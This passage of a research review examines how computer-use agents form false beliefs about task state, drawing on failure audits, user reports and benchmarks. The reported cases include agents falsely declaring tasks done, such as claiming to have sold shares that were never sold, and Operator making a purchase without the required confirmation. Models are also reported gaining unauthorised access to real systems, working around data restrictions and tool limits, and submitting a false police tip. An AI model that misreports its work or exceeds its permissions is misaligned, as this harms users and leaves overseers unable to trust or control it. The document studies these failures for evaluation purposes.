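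The figure of 88 out of 335, or 26 per cent, counts defects that researchers managed to reproduce, not failed runs. It counts each defect once per program, so a defect that ruins every run counts the same as one that appears once a month. Not all 88 produced a false belief. For example, when the phone agent AppAgent tried to tap element 70 on a screen with 66 elements, the program stopped with an error, which made the problem obvious.

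Whether a failure is blamed on the software or the model depends partly on who classifies it. The agent gemini-browser announced that it had saved a file when it had not. The study treats this as a defect in the software, which should have checked for the file. The AI judge in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* would probably have called it a cognitive failure of the model.

### Which error is the cause?

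Depending on the study, the figure closest to a rate of false beliefs is 73 per cent of all tasks, 10 per cent of genuine failures or at most 1 per cent of failed runs. All three could be accurate because the studies tested different agents on different tasks. For the same reason, an average of the three would not be meaningful.

The share of failures attributed to planning depends heavily on what a study counts as a planning error. Sun and colleagues had people label 579 failed runs by agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models, on the web, phones and desktops. Planning errors appeared in 86 per cent of these runs, compared with 35 per cent in the audit by Dong and colleagues. The difference arises partly because Sun and colleagues allowed several labels per run, and partly because they counted premature stopping and repetitive loops as planning errors. Dong and colleagues put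 premature stopping and unnoticed repetition under checking. Counting the 44 runs with those errors under planning instead would raise the audit's planning share from 35 to 71 per cent.

If labellers can assign only one cause to each run, the result also depends on how they choose it. *Aegis* (2025) sorts 142 failed runs by the first subtask that the agent did not complete. *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the step that made failure unrecoverable, and its annotators needed 62.5 hours for 170 runs. *EgoUseBench* (2026) uses the earliest contributing error that the agent never corrected. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) compares failed and successful runs of the same task and finds the point where they diverge. For most agents in that study, the first wrong step was often opening the wrong item's page.

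Suppose the agent on Larkstay tries to click "Reserve" but clicks the advertisement instead. It mistakes the rival's form for Larkstay's, fills it in, submits it and reports that the room is booked. The table shows the cause a labeller would probably name under each rule.

| Study | What counts as the cause | Probable answer for this run |
|---|---|---|
| *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* | Every cause that applies | The missed click, the misread page and the assumption that the click had worked |
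| Dong and colleagues | The earliest failure that makes the run unsuccessful | The missed click, or the missing check if the labeller thinks the agent could easily have gone back |
| Gan and colleagues | The earliest error that seriously reduces the chance of finishing in the steps left | Working on the wrong site |
| *Aegis* | The first subtask not completed | Opening Larkstay's booking form |
| *EgoUseBench* | The earliest contributing error never corrected | The missed click |
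| *Where Did It Go Wrong?* | The point where the run parts from a successful one | The click that opened the rival's page |
| *AgentRx* | The step that makes failure unrecoverable | Submitting the form |

The false belief begins after the missed click and before the agent submits the form, so a rule that selects the earliest error or the point of no return tends to miss it. Rules that count every cause include it, but they also include misreadings that made little difference. Most of these studies label only failed runs, so they would have no record of the belief if the agent had noticed the rival's logo halfway through the form and gone back.

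*AgentAtlas* (2026) proposes recording the kind of mistake separately from its effect. On Larkstay, the mistake might be a misread observation and the effect a wrong final state. This would separate the false belief from the unwanted booking, but the labeller would still have to choose one primary mistake from the misread page, the missed click and the failure to recover. Counting false state beliefs directly would require a label at every step, comparing the page the agent thought it was on with the actual page.

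## Reports from real use

The shops in benchmarks are usually copies, so an agent that orders the wrong item there costs nobody money. When people let an agent use their own accounts, its mistakes can lose them money or send their private details to a stranger. Their reports describe harm that benchmark scores leave out, but rarely include the screenshots and reasoning that would show what the agent believed.

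Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gathered such reports from Reddit and interviews for *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*. They searched Reddit for the names of agents, such as OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use, and for words such as "mistake" and "fault". They found 1,850 posts and kept 221 about unintended consequences of using agents. They also interviewed 14 agent users for 30 to 40 minutes each. Twelve were men, and about half had technical jobs.

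The researchers sorted the problems by stage: understanding the task and planning, acting on the screen, producing a result, and responding to errors. They aimed to describe kinds of failure, not to measure how common each one is. The 221 posts are about 12 per cent of the search results, but this isn't a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs users completed without trouble. Searching for "mistake" and "fault" also favours complaints.

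The interviews don't fully make up for this, because the researchers asked interviewees whether the things they had found on Reddit had also happened to them, which may have prompted some of the answers. The posts also mix real events with fears of things that had not happened, such as one poster's worry that an agent might "get mad or hallucinate" and delete everything on the computer.

### Similar icons and sister sites

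One interviewee repeatedly asked an agent to open the browser Edge, and it opened Feishu, a workplace messaging app, instead. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the two looking alike. That would explain the wrong choice, but the published account doesn't include what the agent did next. The agent falsely believed it was in Edge if it went on to type a web address into Feishu, but had only picked the wrong icon if it closed Feishu and looked for Edge again.

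Another interviewee sent an agent to a social media platform. The agent sometimes reached the official website and sometimes a related portal, such as the company's "open platform", which is typically a site for outside developers. This mistake may be harder to notice than the advertisement on Larkstay, because sister sites tend to share a name and a logo. The web address would probably distinguish them, if the agent received it. Zhang and colleagues classify this case as a planning failure and the Edge case as a failure to adapt to the interface, so wrong-page errors appear in both categories.

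Some agents began doing things unrelated to their task. One user asked a simple question about the weather, and the agent began operating the user's computer, leaving the user wondering whether it was about to change the language. In another story, an agent "suddenly took a break from our coding demo" and looked at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a complete loss of task focus. The agent could instead have opened the photographs with a stray click and then carried on from whatever was on the screen, but the story includes too little detail to tell.

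The Yellowstone story seems to have come from a developer rather than an ordinary user, since it includes the words "our coding demo". Zhang and colleagues cite two posts for it, but both may well describe the same event. People are more likely to repeat a funny story than one about a wrong spreadsheet column, so the number of posts about a failure is a poor measure of how often it happens.

A poster complained that an agent said it was going to the point (637, 20) but went to (1274, 40). Zhang and colleagues list this among inaccurate outputs, but both coordinates are exactly double what they should be, so the cause is probably a scaling fault in the software around the model rather than a wrong choice by the model.

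### Mistakes that users found for themselves

One user reported that an agent accidentally ordered two items and didn't say so. Two posts describe an agent that kept selecting the wrong columns in a Google spreadsheet, often "off by one". Zhang and colleagues present the spreadsheet case as a failure to recognise errors.

In another post, an agent searching for flights chose the 18th and 27th instead of the 19th and 26th. Each date was off by one day, so the agent may have clicked neighbouring squares on a calendar. If it then searched for flights believing it had entered the right dates, that would be hallucinated progress. But Zhang and colleagues also found that agents often continue after recognising an error because they have no effective way to correct it, so continuing with the wrong dates doesn't by itself show that an agent believed they were right.

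Users can only post about mistakes they notice, so their reports are especially likely to miss errors that involve a convincing false belief. Wrong columns are visible in the spreadsheet, but a hotel booking on the wrong site may come with a confirmation number and look like a success until the guest arrives. An agent that believes it has finished will also usually report the task as complete, which gives the user less reason to check.

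### What a wrong page can cost

Reading the wrong page mostly wastes time. Lasting harm tends to begin when the agent sends something.

An agent can send a message to the wrong person if it opens the wrong conversation. One interviewee said that agents failed to recognise the intended recipient when the person's profile name differed from the name the user had given them. If an agent picks the nearest match, the chat window has the expected text box and "send" button, and only the name at the top is wrong. In one controlled test, an agent messaged the wrong colleague. Some apps let the sender delete a message, but the recipient may already have read it.

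An agent can place a duplicate order because it underestimates its progress, the opposite of hallucinated progress. For example, it presses "Place order", the page is slow to respond, and it concludes that the click failed and presses again. It could also add an item to a basket that already contains one from an earlier attempt. It is unclear from the post about the two unwanted items which of these happened, if either did. Another interviewee said that agents may order too much when the user hasn't specified a quantity, which can happen without any false belief.

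If an agent submits a form to the wrong site, the damage can be harder to contain. In the Larkstay example, the rival company keeps whatever the agent submitted, perhaps including a card number. The user may also end up with a room on different cancellation terms, or with two rooms if they notice that Larkstay has no booking and make one themselves.

Users in the study proposed limits that would work even when an agent is wrong about where it is. One suggested a maximum payment, which would reduce the cost of a mistaken purchase but wouldn't stop a misdirected message. Another wanted to set boundaries for agents with something like robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the parts that automated programs should not visit. If the software around the agent let it submit forms only at Larkstay's web address, the rival would never receive the booking. But this rule might not stop the agent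 from using the wrong portal when one company runs two at the same address.

### What developers disclose about mistaken actions

Developers can count mistakes more systematically than users because they choose the tasks and keep the records. OpenAI released Operator, its first widely available browser agent, in January 2025. The accompanying safety report, *Operator System Card* (2025), lists "model mistakes" as a risk alongside harmful tasks and prompt injections (instructions planted in a web page to hijack an agent). In an update that May, OpenAI described model mistakes as actions "misaligned with the user's intent" that could cause harm. That definition covers misclicks and misunderstood requests as well as false beliefs about the state of the task.

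OpenAI tested Operator on 100 sample tasks. Sherwood News reported that Operator made a consequential mistake 13 per cent of the time, for instance by emailing the wrong person, removing email labels in bulk or setting the wrong date for a medication reminder. But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter thezvi, gave 13 per cent as the rate for all errors and 5 per cent for serious ones, such as the misdirected email.

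These figures at least come with a total number of tasks, though a small one. If 5 tasks in 100 went seriously wrong, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 per cent. The examples also don't show why the agent failed. An agent can email the wrong person because it clicked the neighbouring contact, misread a name or misunderstood the request.

OpenAI's main safeguard was to have the model ask the user to confirm before it finalised an action with outside effects, such as a purchase or an email. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse some high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions. According to Mowshowitz, confirmations cut the error rate by 90 per cent, which would leave about one error per 100 tasks instead of 13.

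Confirmations may work less well against false state beliefs than against other mistakes. If the agent is on the rival's form and asks, "Shall I book the Hotel Miramar on Larkstay for two nights?", the user will probably say yes, because that is what they wanted. The question would be a better safeguard if the surrounding software added the current web address and a picture of the form. Asking a second model to confirm that a step is complete raises a similar problem if that model relies on the agent's description.

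A columnist in the NZ Herald described how Operator, on a request involving cheap eggs, bought some through the delivery service Instacart without asking for the required confirmation. It then reported the total as US$19.68. The tip, fees and bag charge that the columnist listed add up to US$18.24, which would leave only US$1.44 for the eggs. The columnist thought that some of the fees had probably been obscured on Instacart's checkout screen. If so, Operator told the user the wrong price because it couldn't see all the fees clearly.

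Later agents can affect more of a user's data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes an agent that combines Operator's browser with tools for running code and access to connected services such as Google Drive.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers newer models. It groups their actions into exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, working around a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in a page-fetching tool. Anthropic does not define any of these groups by a model's mistake about which site it was on or what had happened there.

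One of the unwanted form submissions went unnoticed for more than ten weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The tip mentioned the street named on the page, so the model does not seem to have mistaken the page for another.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models' false belief came from their instructions rather than a misclick. They had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet,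 and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the fictional target had the same name as a real website. That earlier, preliminary account left open whether the models had knowingly ignored the signs, in which case they were not simply mistaken. It also advised testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction not to access the internet still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas the statement about access would give the model a false belief.

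## Controlled tests of whether agents notice that a step failed

In a controlled test, researchers cause the failure themselves, so they know the true state of the website and can compare it with what the agent writes and does next. With recorded runs and users' complaints, readers have to work out afterwards what went wrong and whether the agent noticed.

Researchers can test whether an agent notices a failed step by freezing a run just before a likely error and asking a model only for its next action. They can also have an agent attempt the same task twice, once on a normal website and once on a website they have altered.

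### Freezing a run before a likely error

Zhang and colleagues used frozen runs in MIRAGE-Bench (July 2025). They call an action hallucinated if it is unfaithful to any of the three parts of the model's input: the task instructions (for example, pursuing a goal the user never set), the history of the run (repeating a finished step), or the current observation (clicking a button that isn't there).

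The researchers searched existing benchmarks for situations that kept producing such actions, and chose six.

| Situation | Example | Faithful response |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope question | A colleague asks how long some code will be offline, and the agent has no information about this | Admit it or ask the user |
| Unexpected transition | The agent tries to open another chat, but the window doesn't change | Notice this and try again |
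| Unachievable goal | The user wants a list sorted by "Company eye", a column that doesn't exist | Report the problem |
| Ill-specified instructions | A bug report blames the wrong part of the code | Check the code |
| Flawed history | The agent has made the same useless click three times, or its repair still produces errors | Change approach |
| Pop-up | An advertisement related to the task appears | Close or ignore it |

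Unexpected transitions are the most relevant to false state beliefs. In one run in a simulated software company, an agent had to tell several colleagues that their passwords were invalid. It wrote to Mike Chen first. To reach Mark Johnson, it needed to click a button and then type his username, but it tried to do both in a single click command. The page text showed that the chat window was still on Mike's conversation, but the agent acted as if it had reached Mark and sent Mike the message containing Mark's password.

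Zhang and colleagues point out that such a mistake can lead to others. If Mike replies with a new password, the agent may think the reply came from Mark and set that password for both accounts.

To build repeatable tests from this kind of failure, the researchers had the model Llama 3.3 70B do the company's messaging tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini then found the steps at which Llama switched between colleagues. The researchers replaced the page shown after each switch with the one shown before the switch, so that the switch seemed to have failed. The model under test receives the instructions, the history and the unchanged page, and must choose the next action.

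The comparison is fair in that every model faces the same situation. But each model starts from a history that Llama generated, and the test ends after one action, so a model that would have noticed the mistake a step later still fails. The researchers also chose moments that tend to cause errors, so the results don't measure how often models fail on ordinary steps.

### Results by model

o4-mini also judged the answers. For unexpected transitions, it gave 2 points if the model recognised that its last action had failed and adapted, 1 point if it responded suitably without mentioning the failure, and 0 if it carried on as though the action had worked. The table gives the percentage of cases with 0 points. For flawed histories, 0 points meant repeating the useless action yet again, or treating a software bug as fixed despite visible errors.

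| Model | Unexpected transition | Repeated action | Ignored error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46.2 | 33.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37.2 | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.4 | 59.1 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4 | 43.8 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 45.9 | 41.7 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 36.5 | 21.3 | 7.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.0 | 22.7 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.5 | 32.5 | 18.5 |
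| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.2 | 34.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.9 | 33.3 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7 | 43.5 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 34.5 | 31.1 |

The two DeepSeek models could not process some of the longer cases, so their figures are incomplete. All 13 models are old, and current ones may do better.

Even the best model missed about a fifth of the failed transitions, although the evidence was in its input. The percentages imply only about 78 such cases, so small differences between models mean little. The figures for repeated actions are less stable. When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o three more times with some randomness in its answers, its average for transitions barely changed, at 37.6 per cent, but its average for repeated actions was 23.3 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent before.

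The judge, o4-mini, is another source of error. It gave the same score as human labellers in 75.6 per cent of 160 cases, which were spread roughly evenly over the three scores. The label "hallucinated" may also cover some agents that did notice the failure. The researchers describe an agent that couldn't reach a colleague and filled a project plan with assumed salaries. That agent invented data, but it had noticed that it hadn't reached anyone.

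An agent can repeat an action because it falsely believes that the action keeps working. In one MIRAGE-Bench case, an agent looking for an old order kept clicking a button that did not exist. Its reasoning alternated between going to page 2 and going back to page 1, as if each click had turned the page. By contrast, the agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times in a recorded run probably knew that the step was incomplete.

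The cases of ignored errors come from programming rather than websites. In one of them, an agent hallucinated progress even though there was no screen to misread. Its repair left a program's faulty output unchanged, but the agent took the parts of the output that looked right as a sign that the bug was gone and submitted the repair.

### The same task on a normal and an altered website

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (September 2026) lets agents finish their runs, so it can show whether they catch a mistake before the end, which a frozen run can't. It presents BreakingWeb, a set of 519 tasks on seven working copies of websites, including an email service, a shop, a hotel-booking site and a patient portal. An agent attempts each task once on the normal site and once on a version altered specifically for that task. The instruction and the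 conditions for success stay the same, and the agent keeps no memory of its other attempt.

A program scores each run by comparing the website's stored data before and after the run. Suppose the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read. An agent fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and an unrelated message. The agent's own account of its work doesn't affect the score, and neither does a "Saved" message on the page if the change never reached the server.

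The alterations include near-identical products, slow responses, temporary errors, out-of-date pages and forged confirmations. Each one must be *detectable*, meaning that the agent can discover the true state from the page, an error code or a reopened form. Otherwise, success would depend on luck. Each must also be *recoverable*, meaning that a competent agent can get around it with a limited number of extra actions.

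In one task, the agent has to put the cheapest electronics product, a $7.99 charging cable, in the basket. The altered shop also sells three very similar cables at the same price. The first two attempts to add anything to the basket fail, but the shop reports success each time. An agent that opens the basket can see that the cable isn't there, and its third attempt to add it will work.

The table gives the results in per cent. A belief failure, as before, is a run that the agent declared finished although a required change was missing. An *action failure* is a run that ended without the agent declaring it finished, usually after at least five identical actions in a row. The columns for these two types give their shares of the failures that the researchers classified on the altered sites. The last column covers the runs on altered sites that the agent declared finished, and gives the share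 that had failed.

| Agent | Passed, normal | Passed, altered | Belief failures | Action failures | Declared finished but failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, text | 72.1 | 44.5 | 70.8 | 3.1 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, text | 63.2 | 42.6 | 73.5 | 2.3 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4, text | 61.3 | 35.1 | 76.9 | 1.8 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, text | 33.1 | 15.2 | 82.7 | 2.3 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text | 54.5 | 31.6 | 61.6 | 24.5 | 55 |
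| Claude Sonnet 4.6, text | 50.3 | 28.1 | 78.5 | 16.7 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots | 28.1 | 13.1 | 28.0 | 71.8 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 10.2 | 5.6 | 66.2 | 33.2 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, screenshots | 33.7 | 15.8 | 36.6 | 62.6 | 65 |

The pass rates of the six text-based agents fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points. Belief failures made up 75 per cent of their classified failures, even though their instructions included verifying the task before declaring it complete.

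Four people attempted 140 of the same tasks. On their first attempts, they passed 76.4 per cent on the normal sites and 66.4 per cent on the altered ones, a fall of 10.0 points. When they immediately repeated each task, the fall was 5.7 points. Their first attempts are the fairer comparison with the agents, which had no second try.

The human figures are rough. The participants were research collaborators who seem to have helped design some of the other websites in the benchmark, so they probably knew that a page might mislead them. Four other people repeated 35 of the cases and got the same outcome as the original participants in only 68.6 per cent of them. Still, the agents' pass rates fell by more than twice as much as the humans' did, which suggests that an attentive user could handle most of the alterations.

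### A forged success message

Gemini 3.1 Pro completed one shop task, returning an item, on the normal site. On the altered site, it submitted the return, but the researchers' software intercepted the request and sent back the usual success response, so the shop's stored data did not change. Gemini declared the run finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status, which would have revealed the problem.

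Gemini read the page correctly, and its belief was reasonable at the time because most people would also accept such a confirmation. It needed to open another page to check. The agent that wrote to Mike Chen had evidence against its belief on the page it was viewing, so paying closer attention to that page might have helped.

Forged confirmations were the largest source of trouble in BreakingWeb. They appeared in 504 of the text-based agents' 3,114 altered runs, and 70 per cent of those runs failed. In a smaller test with three agents, pass rates fell with each forged confirmation added to a task, up to three. An agent that checks the first confirmation and tries again can still be wrong if it trusts the next one.

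Agents seem to have much more trouble with changes that silently fail than with look-alike items. In one subset of the tasks, pass rates fell by 4.8 points where the researchers had added only look-alikes, 51.5 points with only silent failures, and 57.1 points with both. These groups contained different tasks, so the comparison isn't fully controlled, but the gap is very large.

Agents are better at noticing a failure that comes with an error page. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) simulated network errors, and a GPT-4o agent's average run on one benchmark fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2 because the agent quickly reported tasks as impossible.

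In a share-trading task in BreakingWeb, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded well to error messages but overlooked a less obvious sign of failure. It had to sell the user's worst-performing holding and buy more of the best one. Its first orders returned errors, so it switched to another type of order. The altered site then returned forged responses that gave the orders' status as "pending". Gemini told the user that it had "successfully sold all 92 shares", but it had sold none.

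### What counts as a belief failure

The 75 per cent figure depends on how BreakingWeb defines a belief failure. A program assigned this label based on the agent's final action and the stored data. It also searched the agent's final reasoning for words such as "saved", "sent" and "done", but only to divide belief failures into two subtypes.

An agent that admits it couldn't finish may therefore count as having a false belief if it ends the run with the ordinary completion action. The word search does little to prevent this, because "the item was not added" contains "added". About 82 per cent of the text-based agents' belief failures contained one of the search words, so admissions are probably a minority.

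The label also covers agents that carried out every step successfully on the wrong item. Claude Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value product among those with five stars. Its order went through, as it believed, but it had bought a look-alike that the researchers had planted. Of the text-based agents' 1,380 belief failures, 515 (37%) occurred in tasks where the main difficulty was identifying the right target. Some of these tasks also included silent failures, so the totals don't separate the two kinds of mistake.

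The 75 per cent also leaves out 250 failed runs that fitted none of the program's categories, most of which ended without a declaration. If these runs are included, belief failures make up about two-thirds of the text-based agents' failures.

The share of declarations that were wrong, 54 to 85 per cent, also needs careful interpretation. Four of the six text-based agents declared 99 to 100 per cent of their altered runs finished. For them, this share is almost the same as the overall failure rate, and a declaration is almost no evidence of whether the task succeeded. Opus 4.7 declared only about 65 per cent of its runs finished. It had passed about 45 per cent of those, compared with 32 per cent of all its altered runs, so its declarations were weak evidence of success.

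These rates come from websites designed to cause trouble, some by deceiving the agent. They would be lower on ordinary sites, though perhaps still high for tasks this difficult. The text-based agents failed an average of 44 per cent of the tasks on the normal sites, and many of those failures probably also ended with the agent declaring the task complete.

### Why better vision would not be enough

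The text-based agents in BreakingWeb received the page's text, the current web address, and any error from their last action. Most of their failures were still belief failures, even though they didn't have to read small print in an image.

Among the three screenshot-only agents, by contrast, 57 per cent of classified failures were action failures, mostly repetitions of one action, and 42 per cent were belief failures. Most of GPT-5.4's classified failures, however, were belief failures. The three agents declared only 38 to 51 per cent of their altered runs finished, and 65 to 94 per cent of those declarations were wrong. Many of their runs failed before a false belief about completion could matter.

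Vision is therefore not the only cause of false beliefs. But we can't tell how much it contributes from comparing screenshot-only agents with text-based ones, because the two groups also used different software, clicked in different ways and received different information. Even on the normal sites, the screenshot-only agents' pass rates were 21 to 51 percentage points lower than those of text-based agents built on the same models.

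In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested a single model, GPT-5.1, in an online shop with screenshots alone, with screenshots that had numbered labels, and with screenshots plus the page's text. At checkout, they raised the total to 120 per cent of the correct price. GPT-5.1's instructions told it to check the total, but with all three inputs it went ahead in every run that reached this point. Labels did raise the share of tasks it completed, from 23 to 63 per cent. In a further test with the page's text, it noticed the error more often when the total was 150 or 200 per cent of the correct price.

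This test used one model in one shop, and it involved a wrong total rather than a failed click. But it fits the same pattern, because better information about the page helped the agent act without making it more likely to question what it saw.

### Agents on the wrong website

Neither main study puts an agent on the wrong website through its own misclick, so neither quite matches the rival's booking form in the Larkstay example. When a chat switch fails in MIRAGE-Bench, the page stays the same. Most of the look-alikes in BreakingWeb are products or messages on the right site.

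Shi and colleagues came closer to testing whether agents notice a wrong page. They changed the link behind the agent's next correct click to lead to another page or site. The link looked normal in the screenshot, but the page's text revealed the destination. With only a general warning that websites might be untrustworthy, all five agents clicked in every run that reached the link, and none completed a task. With detailed safety rules, GPT-4o's click rate fell to 84 per cent, while the others stayed at 100. The study counts the click as the failure and does not measure whether the agent noticed afterwards that it was on the wrong page. An agent could have noticed and still failed to finish within the 15-step limit.

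Kara and colleagues added a pop-up offering free bitcoin to 112 tasks on copies of popular websites. Its button led to an unrelated prank site, and agents pressed it in 87 to 98 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. In a shopping task, one agent then searched for "laptop" in the prank site's search bar, much as the GPT-4V agent had typed Newegg's product into Google. Others recognised that the site was fake and left, but typically ended up on another site instead of the shop.

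Most of the agents eventually reported that the task was impossible. GPT-4o did so in 79 per cent of tasks after it had started, Qwen2.5-VL in 71 per cent and GPT-OSS, a smaller model that reads only text, in 54 per cent. So they often detected that something was wrong, though not necessarily that they were on another website. A prank site should be easier to recognise than a competitor's shop. The agents reached the prank site by deliberately pressing a suspicious button, so the results may over-represent runs in which they were already taking little account of the site's purpose.

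*ScamWorld* (2026) tests agents on fraudulent websites. After the main warning sign first appeared, agents that fell for the fraud took a median of two more actions before the final, harmful one. Only 13 of 492 opened an "About", terms, reviews or contact page. Agents could restate the dubious terms accurately and still go ahead.

Inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour alone calls for caution. *ScamWorld* examined 220 runs in which a deceived agent had raised a specific concern about the website in its last steps and had also written a response with its final action. In 164 of them, the concern appeared in the agent's reasoning but in none of its responses. Someone who saw only the responses and actions would have concluded that the agent had noticed nothing. Similarly, an agent that fills in a rival's booking form may have seen the unfamiliar logo and carried on anyway.

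A direct test could combine the two main designs. Researchers would freeze the Larkstay run just after the click on "Reserve", replace the next page with the rival's booking form, and ask the agent for its reasoning and next action. They would include the web address in only half the cases, then let the runs continue to see whether the agent noticed later. None of these studies ran such a test. In BreakingWeb, the text-based agents received the address and the screenshot-only agents did not, but the two groups differed in too many other ways to show what effect the address had.

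## Controlled tests of recovery from an error

An agent that notices it is on the wrong page still has to get back to the right one. Its overall success rate on a benchmark is a poor measure of this ability, because a run may succeed without any mistake to recover from, or fail because of a single early one. Two agents also rarely make mistakes in the same place, which makes their recoveries hard to compare. To test recovery separately, researchers put an agent in an erroneous state and record what it does next.

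On Larkstay, for example, a researcher could open the rival's booking form, give the agent a history that ends with pressing "Reserve", and let it continue. Two studies from October 2026 work roughly like this but define recovery differently. Bang and colleagues check whether the agent restores an earlier state, while *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether it finishes the task.

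### Producing an error and judging the repair

ReTRACE, a test by Bang and colleagues, uses desktop tasks from OSWorld and from WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. Five models attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept the successful runs. They then replayed each run's actions three times and discarded any run that failed on a replay, because the test works only if the computer responds the same way every time.

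Next, they chose a step in each remaining run as the target state. From there, the same model had to sabotage its own run by taking the computer to a "completely unrelated state". The short version of the test allowed one action for this, or two for GPT-5.4 because it tended to use the first to take a screenshot. The long version allowed five.

These errors are deliberately drastic. If the target were Larkstay's page for the Hotel Miramar, the sabotage might open the computer's settings, which nobody would mistake for a hotel page. ReTRACE therefore tests agents' ability to recover from an error more than their ability to notice one.

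The researchers judge a repair by replaying the rest of the original run from the restored state and checking whether it still completes the task. This can expose changes that the screen doesn't show. They also require the restored screen to match the original almost exactly.

Human annotators preferred ReTRACE's double check to either half alone, but only slightly preferred it to the simpler method of using a GPT-5.4 judge. When the two methods disagreed about whether the agent had restored the state, annotators sided with ReTRACE 54 per cent of the time.

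### Carrying on and being told to go back

In *implicit recovery*, the agent keeps its ordinary instructions and continues from the error. It can see its history, including the sabotage, but it gets no warning that anything is wrong. In *explicit recovery*, the researchers tell the agent that an error has occurred and show it a screenshot of the earlier state, labelled as the state to return to. They also instruct it to compare the current screen with the screenshot before it declares itself done.

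Explicit recovery did 17.86 percentage points better on average. The general-purpose models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B) gained most. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained specifically to operate computers, restored the earlier state by itself in under 1 per cent of cases on OSWorld.

Bang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents can recover but rarely do unless told to. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven, because the explicit instructions also tell the agent where to go and when to stop. An agent without those instructions has no reason to stop at the target. If it returned to Larkstay, pressed "Reserve" properly and filled in the form, it would do what the user wanted but still fail the test, because it would end on a different page.

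The results for different step limits suggest that agents quite often went back and then moved on with the task. With a limit of two steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the earlier state by itself in 27 per cent of cases. With a limit of ten, it did so in only 6 per cent, and GPT-5.4 fell from 18 to 5 per cent. Extra steps are unlikely to have made agents worse at going back, so the low rates for implicit recovery are poor evidence that agents failed to notice the error.

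### When a repair goes wrong

Restoring an earlier state is useful only if the agent then does better. Bang and colleagues first estimated the benefit of perfect restoration on 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed. Another model identified where each run had gone wrong. Software then reset the computer and replayed the run up to an earlier step, so the agent did not have to restore anything itself. The agent succeeded more often from there than when it restarted the task, especially when it had only a few attempts.

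In a second experiment, a separate model checked every step. When it flagged an error, it chose an earlier step to return to, and the agent itself had up to ten steps to restore the state at that step before resuming its task. The table gives the percentage of OSWorld tasks completed, averaged over two runs.

| Agent | Without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27 ± 0.70 | 71.81 ± 1.51 |
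| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76 ± 0.64 | 41.56 ± 4.14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25 ± 1.55 | 15.74 ± 0.65 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88 ± 4.39 | 51.55 ± 2.54 |

The two general-purpose models improved and the two specialised ones got worse, which fits the idea that a bad repair can be worse than no repair. But no change is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The best evidence of a gain comes from another version of the experiment, in which Qwen3.5-9B also saw its history up to the target state. Across three runs, its success rate rose from 39.4 to 44.3 per cent.

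One failure shows how a recovery attempt can produce a false belief about the state. The agent had to change a document's font to Times New Roman, and in the target state the font menu was open. After the recovery attempt, a terminal window covered the document and the menu was gone. The agent still scrolled down to find Times New Roman, and its stated reason was that the font menu was open.

The experiment's design probably made this mistake more likely. After each recovery attempt, the software cut the agent's history back to the target step and added a note that the environment had been recovered, even when the recovery had failed. As on newegg.com, the agent seems to have relied on its record of what should have happened instead of the current screen.

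In another run, the agent had to right-align a text box on a slide. After an imperfect repair, the mouse pointer happened to be on the right-align button, and the agent clicked it without first selecting the text.

### Taking over a run after its first error

AndroidFlux uses mistakes that agents made naturally. It is built on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in Android apps. Lim and colleagues had six agents attempt 112 tasks, and human experts reviewed all 672 runs step by step to find the *first error* in each, meaning the earliest action that failed to advance the task. The team chose 80 cases, each from a different task. They also used an AI labelling system to assemble a larger set of 312 cases. About 91 per cent of the errors that system flagged were correctly identified.

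In one case, the agent needed 29 October, which was visible on the calendar, but moved on to November. In another, it entered the time 00:16:63 instead of 00:16:35. The 80 cases exclude runs whose only error was the final step, so they don't cover an agent whose only mistake was declaring a task finished too early.

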